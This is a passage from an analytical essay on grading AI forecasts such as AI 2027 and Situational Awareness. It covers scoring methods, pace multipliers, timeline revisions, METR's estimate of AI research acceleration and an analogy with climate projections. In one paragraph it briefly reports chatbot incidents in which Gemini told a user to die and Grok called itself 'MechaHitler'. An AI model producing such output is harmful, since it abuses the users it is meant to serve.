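The largest gap is for *AI 2027*, because 22 of the 53 claims were "emerging" or not yet testable. The tracker's maker counted those 22 in the total and reported that 51% of all the claims were confirmed, ahead or on track. The maker also wrote that most claims about AI capabilities were running behind, although only four of the 53 were labeled "behind". Some of the slow ones were presumably among the 13 marked "emerging", so a reader who looked only at the totals would overestimate how well the scenario was doing.

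Partial credit matters most when a forecast is nearly right. The ten State of AI forecasts from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. They score 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit.

A claim's deadline also affects its score. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to chip firms in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. The report defends its one-year limit by arguing that a forecast should be able to fail by a set date. That is reasonable for a yearly list, but the prediction would still have been a useful warning to a company that prepared for the trade war.

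A claim's score can depend on how broadly the claim is read. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected open-source AI to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. The maker of the June scorecard marked this prediction wrong because open Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. The prediction was right if it meant only that the very best models would stay closed. The scorecard's maker chose the broader reading because the essay's advice to lock down AI labs depends on it.

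In another scorecard of the essay, from March 2026, the clearest miss was a different claim, Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest figure then was about $60 billion, but the deadline was still months away, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July. Whether the forecast failed depends on whether the revenue has to belong to one company.

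The choice of which forecasts to grade can determine the result. The four misses in the AI Forecast Ledger include Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Widely publicized predictions tend to be extreme, so a low hit rate among them is weak evidence about forecasters whose predictions get less attention.

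Early gradings also tend to cover the easiest claims. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the start of October 2025, a reader found the story's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and judged progress to be only about a month behind the story's schedule. That review covered just the first six months after the story's publication, a period for which a writer could rely heavily on products that companies had already announced or were clearly building.

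### What held up in the 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's accuracy fell as his story moved further from 2021. Seven of nine claims about 2022 were fully right, five of ten about 2023, and seven of sixteen about 2024. All the claims that failed were at least speculative when he made them. The three predictions that most impressed the grader were that by 2023 the largest models would earn back their training costs within about a year, that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10^25 operations, and that nobody would build substantially bigger models that year.

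Another review counts the last of these as a miss. Collier went through the scenario with Kokotajlo in 2026 and told him that companies did train some bigger models in 2024, which Kokotajlo did not dispute. Neither review specifies how much bigger a model must be to count as "substantially bigger".

Reviewers agree that the technical claims held up better than the political ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) lists the technical successes: text predictors became chatbots, chatbots learned to write notes to themselves before answering, and these systems became agents. The failed predictions include a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. Nardo argues that capabilities have followed steady trends that a forecaster can extend, while nobody has a similar trend line for how voters or presidents will react.

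Counting claims may overstate the gap, because the political claims were linked. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to use moderation to steer public debate. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and their opponents to build separate platforms in response. Instead, several companies became more neutral or moved toward Donald Trump. Much of the failure therefore comes from one wrong assumption. The technical successes were also linked, since each step from text predictor to agent built on the one before.

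Political claims are also harder to check. Kokotajlo called the propaganda forecast a miss, but he thought the effect might have been as large as he had predicted but invisible, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

Two reviewers of *AI 2027* reached nearly opposite conclusions. Nardo finds the technical forecasts roughly on track but a political one wrong, because China was supposed to centralize its AI research by mid-2026 and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. The maker of the 53-claim tracker finds that capabilities are arriving later than the scenario predicted, while security and governance developments are arriving earlier. The main example of an early development is Claude Mythos Preview, which discovered thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI in the story reached that level. Part of the disagreement comes from the tracker's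 maker labelling this as security, since finding software flaws is also a technical ability.

### How other forecasters did

Nobody can tell whether 54% is a good result for the 2021 scenario without knowing how other people would have done on the same claims. The grader compared Kokotajlo only with Isaac Asimov. Kokotajlo scored 3.37 for correctness times difficulty, and Asimov scored 2.50. Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, so the comparison is of little use.

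Forecasts for 2025 have a better baseline, a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analyzed. Respondents came mostly through social media and an AI newsletter. Many were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good on benchmarks and poor on wider effects.

| Measure | Starting point in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
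|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
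| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Like the survey, *AI 2027* overestimated progress on software problems, forecasting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best model got 74.5%. It did far better than the survey on revenue, forecasting $18 billion a year for the leading company by the end of 2025, compared with about $20 billion for OpenAI. But *AI 2027* had a slight advantage because it came out in April 2025, while the survey had given people an OpenAI revenue figure from August 2024.

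LEAP provides a baseline from a more cautious group, made up of more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public. In 2025, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have largely solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had scored 94% on it by September 2026.

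Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, put the largest company's revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

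The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86. But he and most others correctly expected no large effect on jobs or growth by late 2026.

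In LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, both groups expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. A fair baseline for *AI 2027* therefore has to come from around April 2025. Comparing the story with experts' current views would give the experts credit for a year of news that the story's writers didn't have.

Forecasters' errors have also followed other patterns. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. In the 2025 survey, people underestimated revenue. Moving every AI forecast a few years later or earlier would not have reliably corrected these errors.

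A month after Todd's review, Naam (2026) reached almost the opposite verdict on *AI 2027* in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that the tasks AI can finish 80% of the time are more than 100 times as long in the scenario as in either OpenAI's or Google's reports of work inside their own companies. The scenario took its trend from METR's tests, which use tidy tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real research is messier. Naam's comparison weakens the story's larger claim that success on such tasks will soon let AI automate research, though it doesn't show that the writers misjudged the tests. Todd relied more on benchmarks and revenue, so both reviews can be accurate.

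### When forecasters grade themselves

Many people who grade AI forecasts are grading their own. The State of AI editors do this, but they keep the original wording and print a reason for each verdict. They advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits. The AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of its numerical claims and commented on the rest passage by passage.

Outsiders should check the scoring because some claims are hard to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behavior that users encouraged, and users had encouraged some of Grok's. The AI Futures Project called the episode a potential counterexample and left the question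 open. A less friendly grader might have marked the claim wrong.

Some forecasters grade their own work harshly. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest software task that AI would finish half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours of human work, and she gave a 20% chance of less than about 15. By early March, with ten months to go, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, though the estimate was very rough, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. Todd was just as frank about his own errors. But both think AI is advancing quickly, and someone with that view can admit to underestimating it fairly comfortably, because the admission also supports their argument.

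Outside graders often have ties to the forecasters. The grader of the 2021 scenario showed the scores to Lifland, who was then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, and changed several of them afterward. Lifland did not check every claim. Epoch AI wrote up the 2025 survey together with the AI Futures Project. The maker of the *AI 2027* tracker has no connection to the team but uses the team's grading as a reference point, and hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency about AI safety.

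AI models now also do part of the work. Claude did much of the research for both scorecards of *Situational Awareness*. In 2025, the grader of the 2021 scenario tried OpenAI's o3-mini, whose correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 2. The model could not search the web, and it gave a confident verdict on a claim about 2030.

A grader with a stake in the result can still limit bias by setting the rules in advance. The June scorecard lists what would change each verdict. Its "wrong" verdict on open-source AI, for example, will go back to "open" if the best open models fall more than about 18 months behind the closed ones for two generations in a row.

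## Measuring how early or late a scenario runs

When a scenario has AI take over coding in March 2027, its writers may think 2027 is the most likely year, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or just a plausible year that suits the plot. A reader needs to know which they mean before calling the scenario early or late.

The most likely year and the 50% year often differ, because forecasts of new technology are lopsided. An invention that doesn't exist yet can't arrive in the past, but it can arrive decades from now or never. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 gives these chances for some AI milestone:

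| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 10% | 67% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 85% |
| After 2035, or never | 15% | |

The modal year is 2027, which has the highest chance of any single year. The median year is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 70% chance that the milestone won't be reached by the end of that year.

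Statisticians call this shape right-skewed, and real forecasts can be much more skewed than the example. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median is about two and a half years after his 10% date and about 40 years before his 90% date.

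Writing a story step by step can make its date earlier still. Suppose AI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, 30% of taking two, 20% of taking three and 10% of taking four. A writer who picks the most likely duration each time will date both breakthroughs within two years. But the chance of that is 16%, and the most likely total is four years.

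### How the writers' forecasts moved

When *AI 2027* came out, the team's single most likely year for AGI was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than automating coding.

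Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 only in February 2025, so the story kept a date that its lead author had come to think was slightly too early.

| Date of forecast | AGI median, Kokotajlo | AGI median, Lifland | Automated coder median, Kokotajlo | Automated coder median, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
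| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. Lifland's change in July 2025 came from corrections to the team's model and from a METR experiment in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the reversal. One was that METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, compared with their earlier estimate of five and a half.

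Kokotajlo also lowered his standard for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the three years to one. Lowering the standard would have moved his date even if AI had improved exactly as he expected.

The forecasters at FutureSearch, who were the most cautious contributors in April 2025, changed their forecast less. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes many parallels between the story and the news, including a leading company's decision to withhold a model that was good at hacking. But its forecast for the superhuman coder moved only one year earlier, to 2031.

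Comparing a modal year with a median can exaggerate these revisions. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030. Measured from the modal year of 2027, the delay looks like about three and a half years. Several newspapers made a similar mistake when they compared the old modal year with the output of the team's new model. Since August 2026, the team's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some earlier forecasts did not clearly assume this, which makes the latest change harder to interpret.

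### The pace multiplier

Revised forecasts show how the writers' opinions changed. To find out how fast reality was moving through the story, the AI Futures Project estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they take twice as long. The basic calculation is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a point / time reality took to reach it

with both times counted from publication. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after the story came out. OpenAI was worth that much in October, about six months after. Its pace on this measure was between a third and a half.

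If reality hasn't reached the predicted point by the deadline, a grader can estimate the pace from the share of the predicted gain. On SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model got 74.5%, the best score at publication was 72%:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

Progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted, if scores rise in a straight line. Three months is short enough that one strong model released slightly earlier would have changed the result. But the pace was still slow by December, when the best score was 80.9%. That was 68% of the predicted gain in about three times the predicted time, or about 0.23 times the predicted pace.

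In February 2026 AI Futures Project averaged its 15 numerical claims by category and got an overall pace of roughly 65%. Averaging the claims directly gives 75%, and the median claim gives 84%. The difference comes largely from the seven claims about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule, because they count as only one category. If those seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, had a pace of 50%, the average across claims would be 73% and the average across categories would be 60%.

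The team preferred categories because it was more certain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI they could build with it. That is a sensible reason, but it makes the 65% figure depend on a judgement about which measures matter. Someone mainly interested in data centers could reasonably use a higher number.

The slowest category was uplift, meaning how much AI tools speed up the work of the people who use them. The team estimated that uplift had reached only about 17% of what the story predicted. This was partly because AI Futures Project staff, who wrote the story before METR published its experiment with programmers, overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They later suggested that the grading was "arguably" too harsh for this reason.

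For example, suppose a story has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, but actual uplift rises from 1.0 to 1.2. A grader who measures from the story's starting point of 1.2 will record no progress, even though AI's contribution grew as much as predicted. A single multiplier mixes the story's error about the level with its correct prediction of the growth.

To turn a pace into a new date, the team stretches the time since publication, which it counts as 2025.25:

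new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

At a pace of 0.65, the start of 2027 becomes 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65, or about December 2027, and the end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. The takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes one year in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

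The formula assumes a constant pace, which is a strong assumption for a scenario about acceleration. If AI starts to speed up research later than it does in the scenario, every later event may fall further behind. If it starts sooner, a scenario that has been running late can catch up quickly.

By the summer of 2026 the team's estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%, and its August regrading gave a range of 70–90%. AI Futures Project calculated that at a pace of 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo noted that a pace of 60% would move the arrival to early 2028.

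The rise from 65% does not show that AI progress sped up by that much. In August the team dropped older claims, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which removed SWE-bench, one of the clearest misses, from the average. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public AI and for AI that companies use internally. A like-for-like comparison would need the same claims and averaging method on both dates.

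A multiplier also doesn't cover events that may never happen. By August the team counted the story's nationalization of Chinese AI research as more of a miss than a delay, so it would be misleading to say that China is nationalizing AI research at some percentage of the predicted pace. The team accounts for this by checking whether events are roughly on track before measuring how fast they are moving.

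### Five months ahead

In August the team favored a new way to forecast the automated coder, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues assumed that the extra speed, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the team estimated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives November 2027.

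Forecasts from revenue and from the length of tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The team admitted that its existing views might have unconsciously biased its choice of inputs, and Lifland had seen some results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

Less than three months later, all these forecasts changed. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

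Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimating that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the probability of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

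The story's uplift of 1.9 at the end of 2026 isn't directly comparable with 1.7, because 1.9 covers only software research, while 1.7 covers overall progress, which also depends on growth in computing power. Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires software to improve two and a half to three times as fast. By the same proportion, 1.7 overall corresponds to about 2 to 2.4 for software.

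The speedup for individual researchers has to be larger still, because they need computing power to test their ideas and AI does not make the chips faster. In a simple model where research depends equally on labour and experiments, making software progress three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Cotra also allowed for good ideas becoming harder to find, and arrived at an uplift of roughly ten. Anthropic's employees informally reported about twelve. In August Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at two, and the latest METR experiment he cited had measured only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low because developers who relied on AI tended not to take part.

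Five months ahead equals a pace of about 1.25. In nine months, AI's contribution to research went from being the slowest measure in the team's grading to being ahead of schedule. Some of that change was probably real acceleration, but such a large change also shows how poorly anyone could measure that contribution at the start of the year.

The November update moved the forecasts back to 2027. All the forecasters involved now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive that year, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The update includes several ways of estimating the date of the superhuman AI researcher:

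| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
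| Keep only the runs of the team's model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates are close together, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. The August forecasts had also agreed with each other.

### What would undercut the November update

Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment as their most important source, so the update is only as strong as that assessment. Outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Cotra, the missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

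The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Including models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4.

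Bot Mutiny recounts two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the higher figure could be the better guide. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. By Cotra's proportion, software progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast, which is roughly the speed *AI 2027* gives for early 2026. That would put reality more than half a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

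The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hasn't changed lastingly. Anthropic's unreleased models make that view much less plausible, but it will look more likely again if the company's next few models return to the older trend.

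Even a true doubling on well-defined tasks might not carry over to the rest of research. Benchmarks have clear answers, while researchers must also decide which questions are worth asking and notice when a result is misleading. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Some of the support is better than this. Anthropic had itself estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published. METR's team had also not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its expectations are less likely to have biased the result. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems a fair response to strong claims when most of the evidence is hidden.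 The update also includes a warning that it was done quickly and might contain modeling errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

### When a late event counts as a miss

Suppose a scenario forecasts the superhuman AI researcher for 2027 and it arrives in 2028. A grader who checks each year separately will mark the forecast wrong twice, once for predicting the event in 2027 and once for not predicting it in 2028. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. They noticed it when detailed weather models began to predict individual storms. A model that put a real storm 20 kilometres from its true position scored worse than one that predicted no storm, although the first was far more useful to a forecaster.

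A better question for each year is whether the event has happened yet. The table compares both ways of grading over 2027–2030. Scores are squared errors, so lower is better. The last row uses the probabilities from the example at the start of this section.

| Forecast for an event that happens in 2028 | Did it happen this year? | Has it happened yet? |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen in 2027 | 2 | 1 |
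| It will never happen | 1 | 3 |
| The probabilities in the example | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Under the first question, someone who denied the event would ever happen scores better than someone who was a year early. Under the second, the early forecaster loses one point for each year of delay, and the denier keeps losing points until grading ends. The forecaster who gave probabilities does best either way. Meteorologists use the second approach in the ranked probability score.

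But allowing for errors in timing can keep a forecast from ever being counted as wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock described a common defence among experts whose predictions had failed, which was that they were merely "off on timing" and the event would still happen. An expert who expected Quebec to secede in the 1990s could use that argument today. Because some of these defences are true, Tetlock tried giving experts partial credit for them. This narrowed the gap between his worse and better forecasters but did not close it.

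A supporter can make the same defence with a pace multiplier. At a pace of 0.1, the events of early 2027 move to late 2042, and the supporter can still call the scenario correct but slow. This works at any positive pace, however small, so the supporter never has to admit that the scenario failed.

In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that humanity would pass the point of no return by 2030, and in January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030. The milestones differ, but his date hardly moved in five years, so it doesn't seem to be slipping back a year every year. Lifland's median for AGI moved much earlier over roughly the same period, from 2060 to 2035. Still, a forecast can be steady and wrong, and a good record of revisions doesn't establish how late an event must be to count as a miss.

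Writers can separate a delay from an excuse by publishing in advance, for each main event, the latest date at which they would still call the scenario late rather than wrong. One simple rule is to allow a delay as long as the time from the forecast to the predicted date, which is the same as a minimum pace of 0.5. Under this rule, coding automation, which *AI 2027* predicts for the start of 2027, would have until October 2028, and superintelligence, predicted for the end of 2027, would have until October 2030. An event that arrived late but by its latest date would lose points for lateness, as in the table, and a later one would count as a miss.

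The 0.5 limit is arbitrary, and a company making a two-year investment might want a stricter one. But the limit should be set before the result is known and always be measured from the original publication date. If each revision reset the start date, the writers could postpone failure forever. The limit should also be based on the scenario itself, not on a forecaster's full range of possibilities. Lifland's 90% date for the automated coder, October 2070, honestly reflects his uncertainty, but few readers of *AI 2027* would wait that long to judge the scenario.

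It isn't too late to set a limit for *AI 2027*, since its central events are still ahead. Mowshowitz has come close to setting one for the November forecasts. He wrote that, without a deliberate slowdown, it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher had appeared by the end of 2028.

### A good date from a weak model

Even an event that arrives on time doesn't show that the reasoning behind the forecast was sound. The model behind the dates in *AI 2027*, for example, drew criticism long before anyone could know the outcome. In June 2025, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the model had a doubtful structure and too little support from data.

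The dispute centers on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. One of the team's two methods started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of four and a half months. The doubling time stayed constant in some runs of the simulation, and in about as many others it shrank by 10% with each doubling. Ten doublings, which turn 15 minutes into about a month and a half of working time, take 45 months if the doubling time is constant and 29 if it shrinks, before the model adds any speedup from AI research.

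If the doublings keep shortening, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would take about 44 months to reach 15-minute tasks, then pass every possible task length in the next month. titotal reports that when a Reddit user tried this starting point in the team's simulation, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

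A curve like this can still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, as titotal accepted, and the team used it only up to a certain threshold. The more serious complaint was that the original model treated the 10% as certain, even though it strongly affects the result and the team gave little reason for choosing it. The team also supported the curve by noting that companies now release models sooner after training them. But this is evidence against the curve, because if older models sat unreleased for longer, real progress between models was slower than their release dates suggest.

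Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, accepted some of its points and agreed to drop the argument about release dates. An updated version of the model also treated the 10% as uncertain. He still considered it the "least bad" model of AI timelines, and argued that publishing an imperfect model lets other people see the reasoning and improve on it. But titotal thought that being the best of a poor set was not enough, because people might base major decisions on the result. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to differing views on how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places.

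Lifland's case for openness is convincing, since titotal could find these flaws only because the team had published its code. But openness doesn't make the curve more plausible. Lifland seems to have had doubts at the time too. The model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he set his personal median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found.

A different error affected the grading. The team had shared a graph of how it expected time horizons to grow, but had drawn the line incorrectly. In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared METR's measurements with both the graph and the model's actual trajectory for a superhuman coder in March 2027. Progress was slightly faster than the actual trajectory, at 1.04 times its pace, but about a third slower than the line on the graph, at 0.66 times its pace.

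The right figure for judging the model is 1.04, because a drawing mistake doesn't change what the model predicted. But readers saw the graph and few of them ran the code, so 0.66 is the right figure for judging what the team told the public. A grader who reports only 1.04 gives the team credit for a forecast that most people never saw.

By November 2026 the outcome seemed to favor the original model, although it was weaker and the team had tested its newer model more thoroughly. The newer model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration METR estimated, while the dates in the 2025 story were only months off. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, many people will say the original model was right. But the arrival would be poor evidence for that model's shrinking doubling times, which would have taken an AI's time horizon to infinity on the same date even if it had started at 15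 nanoseconds.

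## Judging branches, conditions and harms that were prevented

A forecast can fail because somebody acted to stop the event. Many claims in AI scenarios have the form "if A happens, B will follow", and a grader needs a rule for cases where A never happens.

Graders usually score a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. Suppose an engineer gives a bridge a 70% chance of cracking within a year if trucks over 40 tonnes keep crossing it. If the trucks keep crossing, the grader scores the forecast as normal, but if the town bans them, the grader voids the forecast and leaves it out of the average.

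A void forecast also gets no credit. In elementary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so without this rule a forecaster could build a perfect record from conditions that never hold. The grader can still score any forecast of the condition itself. If the engineer gave the ban only a 5% chance, that was a poor forecast about the town, whatever would have happened to the bridge.

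Conditions are often only partly met. For example, the town might limit trucks to 50 tonnes. Climate researchers have a method for cases like this.

### Old climate projections with corrected emissions

A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a model of how temperature responds to them. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that a model with perfect physics would still have got the warming wrong if its makers had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, as some did. The actual level was a little over 410.

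In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with what happened up to 2017. They first compared the projected warming with the observed warming. Then they compared the warming for each unit of "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

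Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the formula gives the warming from a doubling, in degrees. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent as published, and 14 were consistent after the correction.

| Projection | Warming as published | Warming per unit of forcing |
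|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | Consistent | Too high |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too low | Too low |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | Too high | Consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen, 1981 (one of two scenarios) | Too low | Consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | Too high | Consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | Too low | Too high |
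| The other nine | Consistent | Consistent |

James Hansen's Scenario B, which he called "perhaps the most plausible" of his three, became well known through testimony to Congress. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the modeled warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty. The excess forcing came mainly from methane and from halocarbons, industrial gases that governments had begun to restrict to protect the ozone layer.

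The correction can also count against a projection. Mitchell got the warming almost right in 1970 because two errors roughly cancelled out. He left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so his forcing grew too slowly, and his model ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the response too strong.

The method stops working for Scenario C, in which Hansen assumed drastic cuts in emissions and almost no growth in forcing after 2000. Temperatures keep rising for years after forcing levels off, so dividing the warming by such a small change in forcing gives a misleadingly high response. When real conditions differ that much from the assumed ones, calling the forecast void is safer than correcting it.

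The rise from ten to 14 overstates the improvement. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than assuming no warming. The average score was 0.69 under both tests. Nobody knows the past forcing precisely, and that uncertainty widens the confidence intervals in the second test, which probably helped some projections pass.

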